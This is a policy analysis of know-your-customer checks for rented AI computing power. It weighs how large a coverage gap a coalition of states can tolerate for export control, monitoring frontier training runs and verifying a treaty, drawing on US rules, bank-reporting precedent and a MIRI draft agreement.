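# Coverage gaps in know-your-customer coalitions for AI computing power

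## What customer checks on AI computing power are, and where they apply now

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks require a business to identify its customers and their owners, and to report certain customers or uses to the government. Banks have had to do this for decades, mainly to combat money laundering. Since 2023, researchers, the US government and some technology companies, including Microsoft, have proposed similar requirements for compute providers, which rent out the processing capacity ("compute") of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. These providers range from large cloud firms to operators of a single data centre.

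A government can require customer checks only from providers within its legal reach. If a group of states (a coalition) requires the checks and other states with a lot of AI compute (the holdouts) do not, a customer can avoid the checks by renting from a provider in a holdout. The coalition's coverage is the share of the world's AI compute subject to its checks, and the coverage gap is the rest. The gap matters both as a share and as an absolute amount, because a few per cent of a very large stock may still be enough chips to train a strong model. People disagree about how large a gap is acceptable, partly because they want the checks to serve different purposes.

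### Why developers need thousands of chips, and rent them

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is, physically, a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers again and again as the model works through text, images or code, so that its predictions improve a little each time. Every adjustment takes arithmetic across the whole list, and a strong model may have hundreds of billions of parameters and learn from trillions of words. The unit for this arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation on a pair of numbers, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. (FLOP/s, with the "per second", measures the speed of a chip.)

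Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, performs at most just under a thousand trillion (10^15) operations per second. President Biden's October 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold at training runs of more than 10^26 operations. One H100 running at full speed would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand would need about four months. In practice it would take longer, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. They wait because each chip does a portion of the work and then has to exchange results with the others, over and over. So the developer needs the chips at the same time and on very fast connections, usually in one place.

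No model had reached the 10^26-operation threshold when Heim and Egan (2023) endorsed it that December in a comment to the US Commerce Department, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They expected the next generation of models to cross it. Training compute had grown 55-million-fold since 2010 and was doubling every six to twelve months, according to the longer paper behind that comment, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). At that rate, the largest training runs grow 8- to 64-fold in three years, so any claim about what counts as a frontier training run, meaning one as large as those behind the strongest current models, needs a date.

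Few developers want to build and maintain their own data centre, because the upfront cost is high and a provider can spread it over many customers. Most rent from a small number of providers instead, which is why Egan and Heim saw rented compute as a good place for oversight. But some of the largest developers, such as Google, train on their own chips. Egan and Heim left open whether a scheme should eventually require companies to monitor and record their in-house use as well. Without that requirement, a KYC duty covers only rentals.

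US export rules measure chip speed by total processing performance, or TPP, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The multiplication stops a chip from scoring higher merely by handling shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents, counting a chip with twice the H100's speed as two. The conversion is rough because peak speed leaves out memory and networking, which both matter a good deal in training.

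### One check, step by step

Egan was then at the Harvard Kennedy School and Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They addressed their design to the US government and adapted it from the rules for banks. Hypothetically, a company that nobody at the provider has heard of might ask to rent 10,000 H100s for four months.

The provider first looks at the size of the order, which it already knows because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour. An order of 10,000 chips for 120 days is 28.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 10^26 operations at peak speed. Only the few customers above a threshold would go through the check. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023, and having the government revise it regularly. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower it, because developers could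 then get the same capability from less compute. It could be raised if society became better able to manage the risks. The provider would also have to monitor customers who add capacity gradually, and start the check before they reach the threshold.

Next, the provider identifies the company. Egan and Heim's list includes proof of incorporation, the registered address, the directors and board members, and a tax number, which the provider checks against government registries at home and abroad. Most customers will have these documents ready because they have already shown them to a bank.

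The provider then identifies the company's beneficial owners. The proposal borrows the US definition of a beneficial owner, which is any individual who exercises substantial control over the company or holds at least 25 per cent of it. For each one, the provider collects name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and an official identification number. Shell companies are used to hide these owners, and US Treasury investigators have struggled with them in banking for years. The 25 per cent threshold can also miss owners. If five investors each hold 20 per cent, they count as beneficial owners only if they meet the vaguer test of control.

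The customer also says in general terms what the chips are for and whether it plans to rent them to others. Providers know little about the actual use, because training a model and running a finished one both take a great deal of compute, and some providers sell "confidential" services that technically prevent them from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim propose relying on facts a provider learns from the order itself, such as the type of cluster, how the chips connect, and the hours. From these, a provider can tell that a very large training run is probably under way, but not what the model is learning to do.

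Some customers will match a profile that the government has marked as high-risk, and the provider reports them. The suggested warning signs include:

- a place on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods
- owners, directors or heavy data traffic in a country of concern
- money of unclear origin
- a request for far more compute than current leading models need

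Refusing service is the last step, and it depends on rules outside the KYC scheme. Egan and Heim wanted the United States to require a licence for above-threshold service to organisations on the Entity List. They opposed a ban on all Chinese customers because they thought it would take business from US providers and push China towards its own suppliers.

A provider can also cut off a rented chip in the middle of a run, whereas an exporting government has no practical way to change how anyone uses a chip once it has left for another country. Much of the argument in the two authors' December comment rests on this difference.

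Bank customers have also found ways around such a system. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people began splitting their deposits, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime. An AI developer could likewise divide a project among several providers or company names. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information about customers near the threshold, but competitors who exchange customer lists may violate antitrust law. One way to avoid this is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

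The history of bank reporting suggests that having a law is not enough to count a state as covered. The US reporting duty dates from the early 1970s, but regulators neglected it until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston brought a sharp rise in reports. Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expected compliance for compute to cost far less, since only a handful of customers would meet the threshold.

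### What governments want the checks for

The same check can serve three quite different aims, and the size of gap that would ruin it differs for each.

One aim of customer checks is to enforce export controls. In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced computing chips (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). A Chinese company that cannot buy the chips may still be able to rent them abroad, so the checks are meant to identify who is renting. The targets are few, and a leak does limited harm as long as it adds little to what they already have. Heim and Egan did not regard a small number of restricted chips in Chinese hands as a strategic worry, because China could match that capability at home. On this reasoning, the total gap in coverage matters less than the part of it that the targeted companies can actually rent. Uncovered providers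 do no damage if they turn Chinese customers away for their own reasons, but those who court Chinese customers do a lot, and the targets will look for them.

Spotting dangerous training runs is a different task, because it depends on the size of the run and the developer could come from any country, including coalition members. Much of the benefit is information: a government learns who works at the frontier, sees a sudden jump coming, and can check whether companies keep their voluntary safety promises. A scheme with gaps still provides most of that information, for example if nine of the ten largest developers rent from covered providers. It works much less well against a single developer determined to hide, who needs only one uncovered cluster that is large enough. Even full coverage would miss some dangers. Egan and Heim pointed to models that need little compute but are useful for designing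 toxic chemicals, and a threshold low enough to catch those would flood the government with reports.

The hardest job for KYC is verifying an international agreement, such as a promise by several states not to train models above a certain size. A government that wants to cheat could use its own data centres, where no KYC duty applies because nobody is renting, or tell its providers to file false reports. Protection also falls abruptly as the coverage gap widens. Once the uncovered compute is enough for one forbidden training run, other states have reason to doubt the agreement, even if nobody has cheated. A gap of, say, five per cent might matter little to a government that wants to follow the trend, but be enough to make a treaty fail.

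### What is in force in December 2026

No state appears to run the whole scheme that Egan and Heim described. The United States has parts of it and uses them for export control.

For a long time, US export controls did not cover rented computing power, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore rent chips to a customer even when shipping the same chips to that customer would have required a licence. Chip sellers, however, did have to check who owned the buyer. Guidance of 31 May 2026 from BIS (2026) restates that an exporter needs a licence whenever the headquarters of the buyer or its ultimate parent is in Macau or a country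 under a US arms embargo, such as China.

A narrow KYC duty for rented compute took effect in January 2026 as a condition of licences for shipping certain advanced chips to China. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to have "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Operators that do not need such a licence are not subject to the duty.

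A wider rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres abroad must examine who owns their customers, and supplying significant compute to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries requires a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The licence requirement depends on the customer's home country, so a developer headquartered in London or Dubai with no parent in a listed country does not trigger it, however large the training run.

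The most ambitious US plan came earlier and never took effect. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers training large models, and the department published a proposal on 29 January 2024. The proposal, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would have required every US provider to run a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have had to collect and verify the name, address, means of payment and internet addresses of the customer and its beneficial owners, who were defined by the same 25 per cent test. It would also have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used.

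Egan and Heim had wanted checks only above a high threshold. The department's proposed identity checks had no threshold and covered even free trial accounts, while the separate duty to report training applied only to large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal also applied abroad through foreign resellers, which sell a US provider's capacity. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted that a US provider would have had to drop a reseller that failed to fix its shortcomings within 30 days, and that the Commerce Secretary could have cut off whole countries. But the proposal left a large gap, because a Malaysian company renting out its own chips in its own building was neither a US provider nor a reseller of one, and so would have had no obligations.

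Gilbert + Tobin expected the rule to come into force within the year, largely unchanged. But President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025, and AGORA's copy from that March still labelled the rule "proposed". No final rule seems to have followed. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, is further evidence of this. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors would have had little reason to write it if providers already had a duty to report.

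The House of Representatives has twice passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would settle whether export law covers rented compute. The first version passed by voice vote in September 2024. Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152* shows it going to the Senate Banking Committee the next day, where it stayed. A new version passed on 12 January 2026 and went to the same committee. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* gives the vote as 369 to 22. The new bill would require foreign entities to have an export licence for remote access to controlled technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). It is not itself a KYC law, but providers could not comply with it without knowing their customers. The bill tracker PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it in committee in August 2026, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless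 the Senate acts. The November rule already does part of what the bill would do, but a later administration can undo a regulation more easily than a statute.

Outside the United States, the closest equivalent is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to notify the European Commission if their model took more than 10^25 operations to train. The company that rented out the chips has no matching duty to identify the developer or report the training run, so the Commission depends on developers to come forward. Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 for exporting or transhipping US AI chips, but this rule does not cover who rents them.

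It is less clear which checks apply in the United Kingdom, Singapore and the Gulf states. None of them appears to have a general law requiring compute providers to identify customers and report large runs, but a condition in a chip licence or bilateral deal can have much the same effect, as the January 2026 licences show.

There appears to be no multilateral scheme for customer checks on compute either. Banking has had one since 1989, when the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force. It issues 40 recommendations, including KYC, which members write into their own laws. It also lists jurisdictions that lack proper safeguards and calls on members to treat customers from those places with extra suspicion. In August 2023 the list was North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. A second body, the Egmont Group, links the financial intelligence units of 166 jurisdictions so that a report in one can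 be used in another. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that if the United States acted alone on compute, customers might turn to providers in less regulated places, and global cloud companies might shift their business to foreign entities.

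## The case that a small coalition would cover enough

Heim and Egan wanted the United States to begin at home and bring in allies afterwards, even though they knew that customers could leave for less regulated places. Several other authors who want the US and its allies to use their hold over AI chips reason similarly. None sets out the whole case for a small coalition in one place, but their combined argument rests on five premises. Most are empirical, and later sections test them.

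| Premise | Kind of claim | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| A few states host most AI compute, and a few companies own it | Empirical | How much of the world's AI compute each coalition would cover |
| A frontier run needs a site too large for the provider to overlook | Empirical | How much uncovered compute is enough for a frontier training run |
| Holdouts depend on coalition members for chips | Empirical | Whether the chip-supplying states hold enough leverage; What happens to a gap when new chips stop |
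| Evading the checks costs money and time | Empirical, though the worth of a delay is a judgement | Where compute could move; What enforcement has shown so far |
| A small group can start soon and grow | A forecast about governments | Why a state that hosts data centres might stay out |

### A few states and a few companies

Providers have to carry out the customer checks, so coverage depends on whose law each provider must obey. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough in 2023 for a large training run. US technology companies owned most of them, and firms such as Microsoft and Amazon run theirs in many countries. Egan and Heim therefore expected even a purely domestic US scheme to be "globally significant". This evidence is rough, since the top of the range is four times the bottom and only a minority of the data centres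 held AI chips. A newer estimate, which measures AI compute itself, also supports the case. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) put about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute in the United States in 2025.

Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, is about where to build data centres and is not a KYC proposal. They want democracies to remove the permit and grid delays that hold up construction, so that powerful AI develops under democratic governments. They use "coalition" to mean a loose, informal network of partners.

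Part of their reasoning also applies to customer checks. A government can more easily regulate and inspect a company that has invested in a data centre on its soil than one serving customers from another continent. If coalition members also attract most of the new data centres, coverage rises without any new state joining. But the right partners for building data centres may not be the right members for a KYC scheme. Phillips-Robins and colleagues would work with the Gulf monarchies but warn against relying on them, whereas the more chips a state hosts, the more reason there is to include it in a KYC scheme.

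### Runs too large to overlook

Heim and Egan calculated that a developer would need about 48,000 H100s to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 60 days, assuming the chips reached 40 per cent of their peak speed. A run of that size, which was the US reporting threshold at the time, would cost roughly $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. Fewer than a dozen developers worked at that scale in 2023. Customers who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, and providers often designed the largest clusters for one particular customer, so the provider would know about such a run long before it started.

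The two authors also expected almost all customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, which would leave few borderline cases to investigate.

The Cambridge researcher Belfield argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that regulators could concentrate on the world's five to ten biggest companies in the years ahead. On the trend Belfield used, a frontier run could reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030. It would occupy tens of millions of H100-equivalents and draw five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. The investment would run to hundreds of billions of dollars, more than any university or start-up could raise.

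Belfield also said the argument would fail if extra compute stopped producing better models, developers could not get enough electricity in one place, algorithms became much more efficient, or training across scattered sites became practical. The last two matter most for a coverage gap because they would let a developer use a small or dispersed cluster for work that now takes a huge one.

Even if none of that happens, size only guarantees that the provider notices, and a provider in a country outside the coalition has no duty to tell anyone. Epoch AI, a research group, uses satellite images to estimate when large data centres will open, but the images cannot show who is renting the chips.

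A customer of a coalition provider might disguise its work. Providers can distinguish training from other uses fairly accurately when customers cooperate, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but nobody has systematically tested these methods against customers who try to fool them. The methods also work less well when a customer splits one run across several providers.

### What evasion costs

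A customer who wants to avoid the checks has two options: split the work among covered providers, or leave.

Splitting a training run among providers is the harder of the two. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that a new generation of models usually takes about ten times the training compute of the last. If the checks apply to any customer who uses 10^26 operations, slightly more than the current models took, a developer who wants to train the next model with 10^27 has to divide the work among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold everywhere. Each provider would need tens of thousands of spare chips, and few have that many. The connections between companies' data centres are also far slower than those within a single data centre.

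The argument has two limits. A developer content to match the previous generation of models does not need to split its training run across providers. Neither does a developer that can use a single uncovered provider with enough chips. The argument therefore shows that the coalition can police its own territory, but gives little information about providers outside it.

Heim and Egan expected customers to leave more slowly at first because data protection and data sovereignty laws restrict where some data can go, and because distant data centres respond more slowly. Neither factor does much to keep training from moving. A training run serves no users, so distance hardly matters. Even for finished models, Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that response time is not yet a significant factor in most uses.

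If no uncovered cluster is large enough, a developer has to build one, and the time this takes is a stronger deterrent than the cost of delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated how long a 100-megawatt AI data centre takes from project approval to the first running chips: about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (before any delay from the war with Iran), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. They regard 100 megawatts as too small for frontier training today. At the 2023 pace, the largest training runs grow 4- to 16-fold in two years, so the frontier would advance considerably while the developer waited for a site. They also estimate that a year's delay reduces the value of a 100-megawatt US data centre by about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent, which a determined backer could absorb.

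A developer could also train more slowly on a small uncovered cluster. The run that takes 48,000 H100s 60 days would take 4,000 of them about two years at the same efficiency, so a gap of 4,000 chips would delay that model but not prevent it.

Proponents value the delay because it gives governments time to act. In Heim and Egan's account, US developers would reach each new generation of models first, the government would see the results of their safety tests, and it could then tighten access to compute before anyone else caught up. This was a reasonable expectation in 2023, because President Biden's executive order required US developers to report such results. That order has since been revoked. The checks can still slow an evader down, but the delay is less useful if the government has no regular way of learning what the leading models can do.

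### Starting with few members

Heim and Egan proposed starting with states that have a lot of data-centre capacity, and named the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea. They thought companies could help persuade governments. Microsoft, for example, had already called for customer checks, so it might win over a government like Britain's that was wary of burdening the industry.

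A handful of governments that already cooperate on export controls can agree on a definition of a beneficial owner or a reporting threshold sooner than a hundred that do not. Trager, Harack and colleagues argued in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that a small scheme could also make a broad agreement easier because it serves as an outside option, meaning what the willing states keep if the wider talks fail. Without a scheme, a reluctant government can demand concessions because the others get nothing unless it consents. Once a small scheme is running, the willing states can walk away from the talks and still have it.

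Trager and colleagues also proposed that an international body certify states, and that members restrict trade in AI products and chips with uncertified ones. Each state would normally be tempted to keep trading and let others bear the cost of punishing an offender. To prevent this, the proposal would, after some lead time, require states to write the trade restrictions into their own law in order to be certified. The restrictions would then apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

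The coalition's growth depends mainly on chips. According to O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, and they could refuse chips to states that stay out. Heim and colleagues call this the "club approach" and compare it with banking, where a country's unimpeded access to the US system depends on its compliance with international standards. They warn that it could hurt US chip makers and that it works only while the United States and its partners keep their lead in chips. Chip-exporting countries can also make membership attractive. O'Keefe proposed opening membership to most states willing to accept the rules and offering them a share of the benefits, such as subsidised use of the best models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggested export rules that favour members, preferably negotiated with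 allies rather than imposed on them.

Heim and Egan preferred to rely on goodwill and keep the threat of tougher chip export controls in reserve. They wanted the US Commerce Department to collect figures from cloud companies every six months on how much compute customers in each region were renting. If the figures showed AI developers moving to less regulated places, those controls might be justified. The coalition would not have to predict how many developers would move, but it would need to react quickly, because a data centre that already has its chips can run for years without new ones.

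Banking offers an encouraging precedent, since the Financial Action Task Force grew from a G7 initiative into a worldwide standard. But most governments want to stop terrorist financing and organised crime. Heim and colleagues doubted that governments' interests would align as well on compute, where a government that considers the risks small could use light rules to attract investment, much as Ireland used low corporate taxes.

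### Does any gap make the scheme worthless?

A coalition can do some good without including nearly every state that hosts AI compute, even if everyone with something to hide turns to the states outside it. Such a gap can defeat only one of the three aims outright, a treaty that limits training. In export control, if a Chinese military supplier wants 50,000 chips and finds only 4,000 in a holdout state, the scheme has still kept 46,000 from it.

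Much of the purpose of government monitoring for dangerous models is to find developers who mean no harm, since a company may unintentionally train a model that is useful for cyberattacks. O'Keefe expected that monitoring the largest cloud customers in member states would reliably identify possible frontier developers. The objection that monitoring catches only the innocent applies only to the rarer developer who both intends harm and can pay for a cluster abroad.

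The objection holds in full for a treaty. If the target needs two years to finish a training run on 4,000 chips, an export-control official might count the delay as a success, but for a treaty partner the run is a secret violation.

A treaty can tolerate a coverage gap if the uncovered chips could not complete a forbidden training run while the treaty lasts. In practice, that gap would be very small, and governments would have to be sure of its size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists commitments from every state that hosts large-scale AI compute among a verifier's requirements, because any such state could break the rules itself or rent its chips to a party to the agreement. A small coalition can meet that condition only if nearly all the chips are in its members' territory, and one suggested remedy is to use export controls and energy policy to keep them there.

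The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require much more than customer checks. States would gather their AI chips in a limited number of declared facilities. The treaty might, for example, require that inspectors be able to reach each facility within 12 hours from an international airport. States would give at least 14 days' notice before moving any chips, even within their own borders. Broken chips would count as working until the treaty's monitoring body had arranged to certify their destruction.

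## The case that a small uncovered share defeats the scheme

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, drafted that treaty and believe that even a small gap could defeat it. They start from the argument of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with anything like today's methods. If so, one project anywhere is enough for a catastrophe, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concludes that a halt "must extend to all countries". The four estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next closest developer would probably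 catch up in a couple of years.

Others have drafted treaties with the same reach. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, co-written by Andrea Miotti, would ban developing AI systems above a set amount of compute anywhere in the world. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence. None of these is a KYC proposal, but part of the reasoning applies to any scheme with a gap, whether or not the reader expects extinction.

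### Who leaves first

Coverage measures how much computing power a scheme includes, but not which customers use the rest. Suppose there are 100 large customers, three of whom want to hide their activity, and a scheme covers 95 per cent of the world's compute. If customers were spread across providers at random, the scheme would have about an 86 per cent chance of catching all three (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). But customers choose their providers, and these three have the strongest reason to choose an uncovered one. If the other 5 per cent has room for them, the scheme misses all three.

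If customers with something to hide used uncovered providers, the government running the scheme would see 95 per cent coverage, a long list of identified customers and no suspicious cases, just as it would if no such customers existed. Raising coverage to 98 per cent would not help if the remaining 2 per cent still had room for three of them. Insurers face a similar problem, called adverse selection, in which the people most eager to buy a policy are often those most likely to claim.

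Some evidence suggests that people subject to checks try to evade them. Egan and Heim record that customers became more evasive after the 1985 penalty against the Bank of Boston made US banks start reporting large cash transactions. They also expected a US-only scheme to lose the customers who value privacy most.

MIRI would like its proposed treaty to have at least as many members as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state has joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers. The other four states with nuclear weapons are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined (Israel does not confirm that it has the weapons), and North Korea, which joined and then announced its withdrawal. The states that stayed out or left were therefore largely the ones that wanted the weapons. Even so, few people call the treaty worthless, because it has helped to keep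 the number of nuclear-armed states at nine. Whether a few evaders defeat a scheme depends on how much harm one of them can do.

Customers that leave a covered provider can also expose themselves. Egan and Heim propose that providers keep records of the large orders they refuse as well as those they fill. If a company asks for 10,000 chips and withdraws when the provider asks who owns the company, investigators can follow that trace. They would have no such trace of a developer that went to an uncovered provider from the start.

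### Counting chips instead of shares

The MIRI draft's case for near-universal monitoring depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. A gap of 5 per cent would be a million H100-equivalents, and a gap of 1 per cent would be 200,000. Heim and Egan calculated that a run of 10^26 operations in 60 days would need 48,000 H100s, which is 0.24 per cent of that total.

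MIRI would set its limits far lower. Its draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires monitoring above 10^22, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps both figures. On the draft's assumptions about efficiency, 1,000 H100s could reach the banned level in about 12 days. Those chips are 0.005 per cent of the stock, so they could go uncovered even in a scheme with 99.9 per cent coverage. The draft therefore requires states to register and monitor every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025). Sixteen H100s would need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

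MIRI set the threshold this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and it prefers to err on the side of caution. Its ban would cover retraining some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and chips already delivered keep working, so a gap that is harmless today may become dangerous later. MIRI thinks that, without limits on AI research, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, so its draft restricts such research.

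Even the strictest proposal, MIRI's, accepts a small gap. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI concedes that clusters at its 16-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably. It relies partly on the length of the run, since other governments would have a long time to discover one that lasts two years.

Critics of compute thresholds also give reasons to worry about small gaps, though they do not call for wider coverage. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, draws on the researcher Sara Hooker's 2024 critique to argue that compute is a poor measure of both capability and risk. A finished model can often do better if it uses more compute on each question, for example by reasoning at length before it answers. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that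 rapid growth in this kind of use would "derail" governance by training thresholds, though another version of the paper, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, uses the phrase "potentially undermine". If Ord is right, a developer could train a modest model in a small gap and compensate by using more compute on each question.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared published test scores to see how far models can make up for less training by processing more text when answering. On a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations could match those trained with ten times as much, but they needed to process about 1.6 million tokens (short pieces of text), against 111,300 for the larger models. Scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, which limits how much training this method can replace.

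Ruiloba Portilla found Ord's other argument harder to dismiss. A model that reasons at length can produce good training material for a successor of similar size, which might then be much more capable without a larger training run. The cost of running a model that reaches a given score has been falling about 73-fold a year, so this material is getting cheaper to produce, although the data do not show whether companies already train this way. The study was a MIRI fellowship project mentored by Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, so it comes from people with an interest in defending thresholds. If Ord is right, wider coverage would not solve the problem, because a provider inside the coalition would not report a run below the threshold either.

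### Developers that rent from nobody

Customer checks do not reach a state that trains models on its own chips, whether it is a holdout or a coalition member with a secret project. The MIRI draft counts non-member countries and members' secret state projects among the main threats to the agreement. It expresses doubt that large secret state-run sites exist today, but expects that governments may build them once they see how advanced AI could increase their power.

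Companies that train on their own chips also fall outside the scheme, and they use a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. A coalition can extend the duty to in-house use by companies under its laws, as Egan and Heim suggested it might, but not to use by a foreign government.

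To find a state's own training runs, other governments have to look for the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory through any resale, because a state that has them could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. Each cluster would draw only about six megawatts, too little to be detected by its power use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centres, inspecting suspected sites, and examining building designs for hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from nuclear inspections.

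This part of the case against customer checks holds even at 100 per cent coverage, but it applies only to states that have, or can get, enough chips for their planned run. Other states have to rent computing power, so the checks still matter for them.

### Spare capacity, a willing provider and secrecy

The three customers in the example escape only if the uncovered providers have room for them, accept them and stay unnoticed.

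A lot of compute is outside the best-known companies. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest was also in use. Supply was tight in the first months of 2026, and rental prices rose by about 30 per cent.

Suppose the uncovered 5 per cent is a million H100s and each of the three customers plans a run of 10^26 operations. The three runs together need 144,000 chips for 60 days. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use, including trial runs, can be two to four times that of the final run. Finishing everything in the same 60 days would then take 288,000 to 576,000 chips, and providers would have to push out many of their other customers.

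Enough money can persuade a provider to rent a whole data centre to one customer. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of another, although the two companies compete. A hidden customer backed by a state could make a similar offer. One with less money would have to wait, train a smaller model or submit to the checks.

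The location of the million chips also matters. If they are scattered across sites of 5,000, none of the three customers can train in the usual way, on one large cluster. If one site has room for a single run, the scheme misses one customer, and the other two have to change their plans. Wider coverage helps here if it includes the large sites. Adding a state with many small sites might raise the coverage figure considerably without affecting the hidden customers.

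A provider without a legal duty to check may still turn away a customer who could endanger its chip supply or reputation. The US rule of November 2026 adds legal pressure when the customer is Chinese. But the customer needs only one provider to accept it, and may be able to deceive one that would otherwise refuse. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of the information that providers routinely collect, including names, billing addresses and internet addresses. They suggest that providers might need to copy banks, which sometimes commission intelligence reports on risky clients and their owners. A provider in a holdout has little reason to pay for such reports.

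MIRI's draft responds to the gap with a duty not to assist, which would bar people and companies from member states, wherever they are, from funding, hosting or equipping banned research in a non-member state. This would bind a US-owned data centre there, for example, but not a locally owned and funded company. The gap would be harmless, whatever its size, if every uncovered provider refused dangerous customers, but a few refusals would change little because those customers would keep looking.

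A large run is harder to hide than a small one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Many of the others can probably be traced too, and the remaining million or so is a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could hide. A site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to keep secret, although nobody can rule one out completely. The MIRI draft puts the smallest site that intelligence services could probably find at around 10,000. It describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 and quite difficult below 100. On these estimates, other governments would probably notice a site with the 48,000 chips needed for a run of 10^26 operations but could easily miss one with the 1,000 chips needed for 10^24. The argument that a tiny gap is fatal is therefore much stronger for MIRI's limits than for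 a scheme that watches only the largest runs.

A holdout that hosts the run has broken no promise, so discovery helps only if other states then act. MIRI proposes escalating responses, from sanctions to cyber operations to seizing or disabling the chips. It cites the treatment of North Korea as a precedent, but that country built nuclear weapons despite sanctions from most of the world. A government that only wants to know who is working at the frontier needs much less, and finding the site gives it a place to start.

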